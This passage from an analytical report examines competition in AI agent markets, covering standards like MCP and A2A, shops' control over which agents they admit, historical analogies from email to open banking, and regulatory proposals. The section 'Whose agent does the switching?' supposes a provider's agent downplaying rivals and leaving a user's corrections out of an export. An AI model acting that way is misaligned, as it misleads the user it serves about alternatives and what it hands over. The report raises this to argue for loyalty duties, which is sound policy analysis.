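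None of these standards requires a shop to accept every agent. MCP defines the format of a request, but the shop decides whose requests to answer, much as Google decides which mail Gmail accepts.

### Who controls the standards

A company that controls a standard could change it to suit its own products. Anthropic addressed this worry in December 2025 by giving MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many shared software projects. At the same time, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a free AI agent. Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. Neither transfer included the commerce standards.

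The foundation's board controls its budget and decides which projects to admit, while MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Anyone can use the protocol without joining the foundation or paying. Anthropic can therefore no longer withdraw MCP or close it to rivals on its own.

The leading companies still have a lot of influence. The foundation's top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include the three companies with the most chatbot users.

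The Autorité is concerned about this kind of arrangement. It recognises that common standards can encourage innovation, but warns that a few operators could control them and that barriers between competing standards could split the market. Large companies can also afford to send people to develop standards, and new companies then have to follow rules they had no part in writing. The Autorité recommends that the processes for agentic commerce be transparent and as open as security allows, and that no dominant company, or group that includes dominant companies, be able to impose its own conditions.

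Moving a standard to a non-profit meets only part of this recommendation, because a group of large companies can run a non-profit. Still, eight members with different interests are less likely than a single owner to favour one agent. For example, Amazon wants to keep other companies' agents out of its store, while Google and OpenAI want theirs to have access.

The commerce standards seem more worrying. OpenAI and Google compete for the same users and have launched overlapping standards. A large retailer can support both, but a small shop might support only the one that brings it the most customers. That would recreate the indirect network effect that Katz and Shapiro described, with the standard in place of the computer. A small agent can avoid this effect by supporting both standards, as long as both stay open.

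### Which agents get in

Several retailers have agreed to sell through particular agents. In September 2025, OpenAI began offering purchases from American Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT and said merchants using Shopify would follow. Walmart announced a partnership with OpenAI the next month, and in January 2026 it announced that people would also be able to buy its products through Google's Gemini. Walmart's deals were therefore not exclusive, but both OpenAI and Google had hundreds of millions of users.

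To see roughly why size matters, suppose one in 1,000 users of any agent places an extra order with the ink shop each year, and the shop earns $5 on each of those orders.

| Agent's users | Extra profit for the shop each year | Worth connecting at $2,000 a year? | Worth connecting at $50 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 50,000 | $250 | No | Yes |

If negotiating with an agent's maker, checking the agent's security and maintaining a separate connection costs the shop $2,000 a year, the agent needs 400,000 users to justify the cost. If a shared standard reduces the cost to $50, the agent needs 10,000. A standard that any agent could use without approval would bring the number close to zero, so even Rosa's home-made agent could order ink.

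A provider's size doesn't guarantee its agent access to websites. Amazon blocked Muse even though its owner, Meta, has billions of users on its other services. Amazon already has plenty of customers and its own agents, so it gains less from Meta than a small shop would. Constantin notes that the two companies are business partners. When the Perplexity case began, CX Dive suggested that Amazon wants to work with outside agents on its own terms, not to exclude them all. Meta could probably get a deal more easily than a start-up could, because it has more to offer in return.

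Security checks could favour large agents even if no shop intends it. Engineers are developing ways for an agent to sign its requests cryptographically, so that a website can confirm who operates it. This would answer Amazon's complaint about disguised agents, and a hobbyist could sign requests too. But a signature proves only who sent a request, as DKIM does for email. The shop still has to decide whether to trust the sender. It will have seen millions of orders from a large company's agent and perhaps three from Rosa's. Small mail servers had the same problem with sender reputation.

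An agent that uses Rosa's browser avoids this difficulty because the shop already knows her as a customer. Open websites are therefore especially valuable to self-hosted agents and start-ups, even if official interfaces work better. If shops admit only agents they have approved, the number Rosa can choose from will depend on how many companies the shops consider worth approving.

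## What the cases have in common and what they imply for agents

If shops admit only the agents they have approved, a few companies could end up with most of the market even though anyone may build an agent. Something similar happened in several of the earlier cases. The table compares all nine, with phone numbers and bank accounts on separate rows.

| Case | What was open | What favoured large companies | Measure tried | What the measure changed |
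|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone could run a server | Spam, upkeep and office packages | A shared standard and movable domain names | Domain owners can leave easily, but Google and Microsoft still grew |
| Bitcoin mining | Anyone could mine | Irregular income and convenience | A protocol that lets pool members choose payments | Very little so far, because few miners use it |
| Mastodon and Bluesky | Anyone could host accounts | Default hosts, upkeep and the effort of choosing | Followers stay with a user who moves | Leaving became easier, but few people leave |
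| Messaging | Very little, apart from XMPP | Network effects | An EU duty to connect WhatsApp with rivals | Two small apps connected, with no visible effect on shares |
| Phone numbers | Customers could switch, but lost their number | Switching costs and the cost of building networks | Compulsory portability | Prices fell in most studies, while shares moved in both directions |
| Bank accounts | Little, unless customers shared passwords | Weak competition for existing customers | Compulsory access for licensed companies | New services reached customers, with little effect on banks' shares |
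| OpenClaw | Software, memory files and choice of model | Upkeep, security and the cost of a model | A free licence and plain text files | Users can change model or computer and keep their files |
| Company-run agents | Many models to build on | Existing products, defaults and accumulated permissions | Tools that import memories | Some memories move, but the effect on shares is unknown |
| Android and WhatsApp | Ordinary apps could run on Android | Control of the phone and of WhatsApp | EU orders to admit rival assistants | WhatsApp must admit rivals for free, and Android access starts in August 2027 |
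| Websites | Pages that any browser can load | Shops choose which agents to admit | Shared standards for agents | Connecting costs less, but shops can still refuse |

No measure in the table clearly made a market less concentrated. The best-documented benefit is lower phone prices, which customers got even where the largest company kept or increased its share.

This may understate what openness achieved, because nobody can observe what email would look like without a shared standard. AOL's closed messaging market had an HHI of about 4,300 in 2003, while the figure for email domains is now probably below 900. Part of that gap exists because the first figure counts users and the second counts domains. But a small mail host's customers could write to everyone from their first day, which probably helped many small hosts survive. By the time regulators opened messaging, one company already had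 nearly everyone's contacts.

### Work that people hand over

Email and mining concentrated without strong network effects. In both, people handed a specialist a job it could do much more easily than they could, such as filtering spam or absorbing long stretches without a mining reward. This also gave the specialist some control. Messaging users stayed with a service because their contacts were there, so a rival could fail even with better software.

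The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Connecting two networks helps when people stay for their contacts, but it doesn't reduce the work for someone who is tired of installing security updates. Filtering companies let small mail hosts buy protection they could not build, and a protocol change made Bluesky's relays much cheaper to run. For self-hosted agents, automatic updates and a sandbox that is on by default might help more than another communication standard.

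Bundling and defaults appear in both kinds of market. Businesses got email with their office software, miners got a pool with their machines, and newcomers to Mastodon got mastodon.social, all without having to compare the alternatives first.

### Which pattern fits each part of an agent

The model layer looks most like the ownership of mining machines. Large companies have lower costs, but network effects are weak and customers can often switch easily. A few suppliers may therefore be enough to keep prices down, if they sell to competing agents on fair terms. The suppliers' independence also matters, because several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

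Like mail server software, agent software is free and anyone can run it, but most people will have a company run it for them. Many hosts could share this business if small ones can buy good security from specialists.

An agent's memory, like a phone number, discourages users from switching providers when they can't take it with them. Portability rules should work fairly well here even though memory is less uniform than a number, but the phone cases suggest that the rules would improve how providers treat users more than they would change market shares.

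Agents' connections to other services resemble bank accounts before open banking, since the owner of each service decides who gets access. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, OReilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that authorised AI programs need guaranteed permission to read a user's data on services such as Gmail and Slack and to act there. An agent that could only read the data could notice that two meetings clash but could not move either one. Acting is riskier than reading, so services will probably resist it more.

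Distribution, the way an agent reaches its users, is the part most likely to stay concentrated. Few companies own a phone operating system, a popular messaging app or an office suite, and a start-up can't copy these as it could copy an agent's design.

A user's choice of provider is limited by the kind of access that the fewest providers have. Suppose 50 companies sell capable agents, 12 of them can connect to Omar's mailbox, and three of those 12 can also order from his usual shops. If he wants both, he has three providers to choose from. Another 50 start-ups would not give him more choice until some of them got both kinds of access.

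### Could agents develop network effects?

An agent that arranges meetings by email works with anyone who has email, so its user gains little from being on the largest service. That could change if agents began dealing directly with other agents from the same provider.

Suppose an agent arranges 20 meetings a month. When both people use the same provider, their agents compare calendars and settle the time without help. When the providers differ, the agents exchange emails and each user spends two minutes sorting out misunderstandings. Someone on a service with 60% of users would have eight meetings a month with outsiders and spend 16 minutes on them, compared with 16 meetings and 32 minutes for someone on a service with 20%. The larger service would therefore save its user 16 minutes a month, an advantage similar to the one Hong Kong's largest phone company gained from cheap calls within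 a network.

A shared protocol such as A2A could remove this difference, but only if it lets agents from different providers do everything together that agents from one provider can. The connection between WhatsApp and Balsio still lacks calls and other features, so an agent provider could likewise comply with a standard while keeping some features for its own agents.

Trust could produce another network effect. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as agents make tasks cheap to carry out, the ability to check the results becomes scarce. They expect companies to compete on how reliably they can certify and insure an agent's work, and they predict network effects "in trusted outcomes". A provider with a million completed purchases can show shops and insurers its error rate. More shops then accept its agent, which brings more users and a longer record.

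Having much more user data than a competitor may give a provider only a small advantage on common tasks. Suppose a provider wants to know how often colleagues accept a proposed Friday meeting, and the true figure is 50%. With 10,000 past proposals, its estimate would typically be wrong by about half a percentage point. With a million, the error would be about 0.05 points, but an agent would make the same proposal either way.

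Data gives large providers a bigger advantage on rare tasks. A provider with 10,000 users may never have seen anyone dispute a bill from a particular water company, while one with 100 million has probably seen hundreds of cases. Large mail hosts have a similar advantage in filtering spam. Data should not concentrate the market much if people mostly want help with meetings and email, but it could if they want agents to handle unusual disputes.

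### The case for consolidation

*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026), a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville, who summarised the report, lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the two companies' assistants. The assistants draw on these products, many of which steer people towards the same company's other services.

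Colville expects a dominant agent provider to charge merchants high commissions, favour advertisers and use what it knows about each customer to help sellers set prices. He accepts that these risks are lower if users can easily switch agents, so his argument depends on lock-in as well as size.

The earlier cases support much of this forecast. Google and Microsoft gained email customers through their office packages, and in the search experiment, many people kept whatever default they were given. But the number of products is a poor measure of the advantage, because a mailbox and a phone's operating system matter far more to an agent than a television service does.

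The cases fit a small group of large providers better than a single monopoly. Two companies lead email hosting and five pools lead mining, while AOL lost its lead in messaging despite a large network. Bluesky's hosting is close to a monopoly, but the company built the network, and most users have little reason to care who hosts them. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew without owning a phone operating system or an office suite.

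A financial crash could make that group smaller. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares the AI boom with the railways and warns that dominant companies could absorb weaker rivals after a bust unless regulators act first. Merger law is more useful against such acquisitions than against a company's own growth. If a company with 28% of the market bought one with 10%, the HHI would rise by 560 points, far above the 100-point threshold in the US guidelines. But a regulator may find it hard to block the sale of a company that would otherwise close and leave its users without an agent.

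### The case for dispersal

*How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* (Ahn, 2026) compares today's AI with mainframes, the large central computers that people used through terminals before personal computers put processing power on their desks. Ahn expects large companies to keep training the most advanced models, while phones and laptops increasingly run smaller models and adapt them to their owners. Personal data would often stay on the device.

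OpenClaw partly supports this, because a good home computer can already run a model roughly as capable as the ones that made OpenClaw popular. But Ahn's forecast is about where the computing happens, and an agent can run on Lena's phone while Google still supplies the model, the software and the updates. The personal computer is a mixed precedent for the same reason. Millions of people owned one, but most of them ran Microsoft's operating system. Local processing would improve privacy and perhaps control, but it wouldn't necessarily increase the number of providers.

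In *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Walsh reports a prediction by Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab that every person could have five or ten agents, and that organisations and even household appliances would have their own. Raskar leads Project NANDA, which works on shared ways for agents to find one another, prove who they are and coordinate. He too compares this with the web's common foundations, which no single company controls.

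Raskar is also pessimistic. He thinks that nine out of ten possible paths lead to agents under corporate control, so his vision is better read as something he wants to build than as a forecast. Email shows the limits of such a project, because the Domain Name System let anyone find any mail server but couldn't make Gmail accept their mail. NANDA's work on verification could matter more than its directories if it gave small agents a reputation that shops trusted and that the agents kept when their owners changed hosts.

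Marro and Torr argue that agents can translate between any two services, and they base this partly on how quickly agents have learned to use websites. On WebArena, a test of ordinary web tasks, agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can.

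WebArena, however, measures agents' skill on test sites that don't try to keep them out. Amazon blocked Muse because it was unauthorised, and making it more capable wouldn't change that. Marro and Torr acknowledge that terms of service often forbid automated access and that platforms are already defending themselves. Their forecast is most convincing where a service can't easily tell an agent from its user, or has little reason to refuse it.

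Agents could also weaken network effects without any service's permission. In AOL's time, Trillian let people use three messaging networks from one program. An agent could do this across many more services, giving its user one inbox whichever apps their friends prefer. The user would still need an account on each service, but would no longer have to remember to open a new messaging app.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also suggests that switching will become easier, but for a different reason. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of measurable tasks, such as copying a user's records to a new service, to fall towards the price of computing. But someone still has to check the result. In the earlier example, Omar needed 104 minutes to change agents, including 24 minutes to reconnect eight accounts. If software copied everything else and he spent 15 minutes checking it, he would need 39 minutes.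 A new agent that saved him five more minutes a week would make up that time in about eight weeks instead of five months.

### Whose agent does the switching?

These arguments work best if the agent serves its user. Most people will probably rent their agent from a provider, which loses a customer when they leave. Suppose Omar asks his agent to find a better one and move everything to it. The provider could have instructed the agent to play down the alternatives or leave his corrections out of the export. The agent might then make other companies' products easier to leave, but not itself or anything else its provider sells.

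The new provider has the opposite incentive. Its agent could log in to the old service, collect what it finds and rebuild Omar's scheduled tasks. The old provider might block it, as Amazon blocked Muse, but the attempt would not depend on the old agent's honesty. A legal right for users to authorise another company to collect their data would make blocking harder.

A new provider can't help someone who never considers leaving, though. In the search experiment, many people underestimated Bing until they tried it. An agent that reads the news for its user and recommends products could prolong that kind of mistake by never mentioning its rivals. The objection is therefore more serious for learning about alternatives than for the work of moving.

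*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) favours agents that represent their users over agents that belong to platforms. OpenClaw users already have a partial safeguard, because they can ask models from several companies the same question and compare the answers. According to Claw Times, the UK regulators' foresight paper from March 2026 warned that relying on one agent provider could lock organisations in, but noted that agents could also reduce lock-in by connecting different systems.

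### What regulators have said so far

The Autorité de la concurrence thinks it is too early to say how the market will settle. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) presented the Autorité's July opinion as a warning about three companies' dominance, but the market share behind that warning covers chatbots in general. The Autorité's caution seems reasonable because nobody has published how many people give each agent ongoing access to their accounts.

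British regulators have concentrated on how providers behave. On 16 November, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint letter to ministers through their shared forum, the DRCF (2026). They wrote that some companies had approached them early, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open". *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the passage.

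According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which draws on two published accounts of the letter, the regulators expect providers to check before launch whether they need authorisation, to leave users in control, and to guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Banks and telephone companies keep their duties to customers who act through an agent.

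A bank that remains responsible for an agent's mistakes has a reason to work only with agents it knows well, which may mean those from large companies. The regulators could reduce this risk to competition by saying which checks are enough, so that small providers know what they have to pass.

Muse launched in the UK eight days after the letter. The CMA (2026) said that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussions. It also said that suppliers must let people easily control what an agent can access and how much it does on its own. These are consumer protection rules, which can improve an agent without making it easier to replace.

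The government could influence the market more directly through its own websites. Loosemore notes that no senior figure has published a position on how agents may use public services on citizens' behalf. If tax and benefits offices accepted any agent that met a published standard, a small provider could connect to at least these important services on the same terms as Meta.

### Proposals that remain untried

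Sally Hubbard argues in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when the agents don't. StreamingMeme's *Open Markets Institute Warns Policymakers* (2026) reports that she recommends fiduciary duties, like those of a lawyer or trustee.

A duty of loyalty to users would be useful even if only three providers survived, because it would limit how they use their market position. Suppose one shop sells a printer cartridge for $40 and pays the provider a $2 commission, while another sells the same cartridge for $38 and pays nothing. A loyal agent would buy the $38 one. A regulator could send each agent a thousand requests like this and count how often it chooses the worse deal for the user.

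Many decisions are harder to judge. One hotel may cost more but have better reviews, and an agent could give a plausible reason for choosing either. The duty could also end free services that depend on commissions, and its legal costs would burden small companies most. But it might help those companies get bank data if the United States allows access only to companies that owe customers such a duty. A narrow version would be easier to enforce. When a user asks to leave, the agent would have to export everything the user is entitled to, without arguing.

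A draft bill from US Senator Mark Warner would require platforms to admit agents acting for users on fair and non-discriminatory terms. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would write the rules and keep a registry of trusted providers, while the government's standards institute would identify suitable protocols. Warner proposed similar rights for social media users in 2019. Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* links the idea to earlier rules that opened American telephone markets.

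This addresses the connections that a start-up can't build by itself, and it would also cover platforms that never let outsiders in. Claw Times notes that such platforms can achieve what Meta wanted on WhatsApp without attracting the same scrutiny. But the registry could become another obstacle. Without an exception for hobbyists' agents, like the Android opt-out, the law would open platforms mainly to companies that can afford to register.

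*AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a related duty for model companies to treat outside developers neutrally when selling them access. This would protect agent companies from a supplier that also competes with them. But equal treatment is hard to define, because an agent that runs all night costs more to serve than an occasional chat.

A stricter rule would forbid the owner of a major operating system or marketplace from running its own personal agent. The Open Markets Institute has called on authorities to break up dominant gatekeepers in AI. Separation would remove the platform owner's motive to favour its own agent, so regulators would no longer have to compare Gemini's access to Android with other agents' access, feature by feature.

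Separation would also remove some advantages. Marciniak recognises that a company which controls several layers can lower costs and offer a more coherent service, even though customers then find it hard to leave. A separated phone maker could still sell the default position to the highest bidder, which would probably be a large agent company. Separation also wouldn't directly reduce OpenAI's share, since OpenAI gained it without a phone system.

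The EU already has milder tools than a break-up. According to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, phone platforms must let users remove a preinstalled agent unless it is essential, and must offer a choice screen if the Commission designates their agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. In *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warns that AI could change which intermediaries are important and soon make rules built around today's large platforms outdated. That is a good reason to try reversible measures before a break-up, which would be very hard to undo.

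**Public and cooperative agents.** In a passage quoted in *Fragments* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest that if companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially, the United States should nationalise them and run them as national laboratories under democratic control. This differs from buying shares in successful companies, which the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls unworkable.

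A public laboratory could keep supplying a good model to independent agents if private companies raised their prices or stopped releasing open-weight models. It would be more troubling for the state to run the agents too, because it would then hold citizens' mail, calendars and purchase records. A government could fund the model and leave the agents and their memory to others.

A cooperative owned by its users would have less reason to sell their attention or make leaving difficult, but it would be expensive for members while it was small. If it spent $400,000 a year on staff to maintain the software and handle security, each of 1,000 members would pay about $33 a month for the staff, plus perhaps $14 for a cheap model. With 10,000 members, the staff would cost each member about $3.30 a month, for a total of around $17. Northsky, the cooperative that hosts Bluesky accounts, had 1,196 in September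 2026. Unless it shared a security team with other cooperatives, an agent cooperative would have to grow well beyond that while competing with a free product from Meta.
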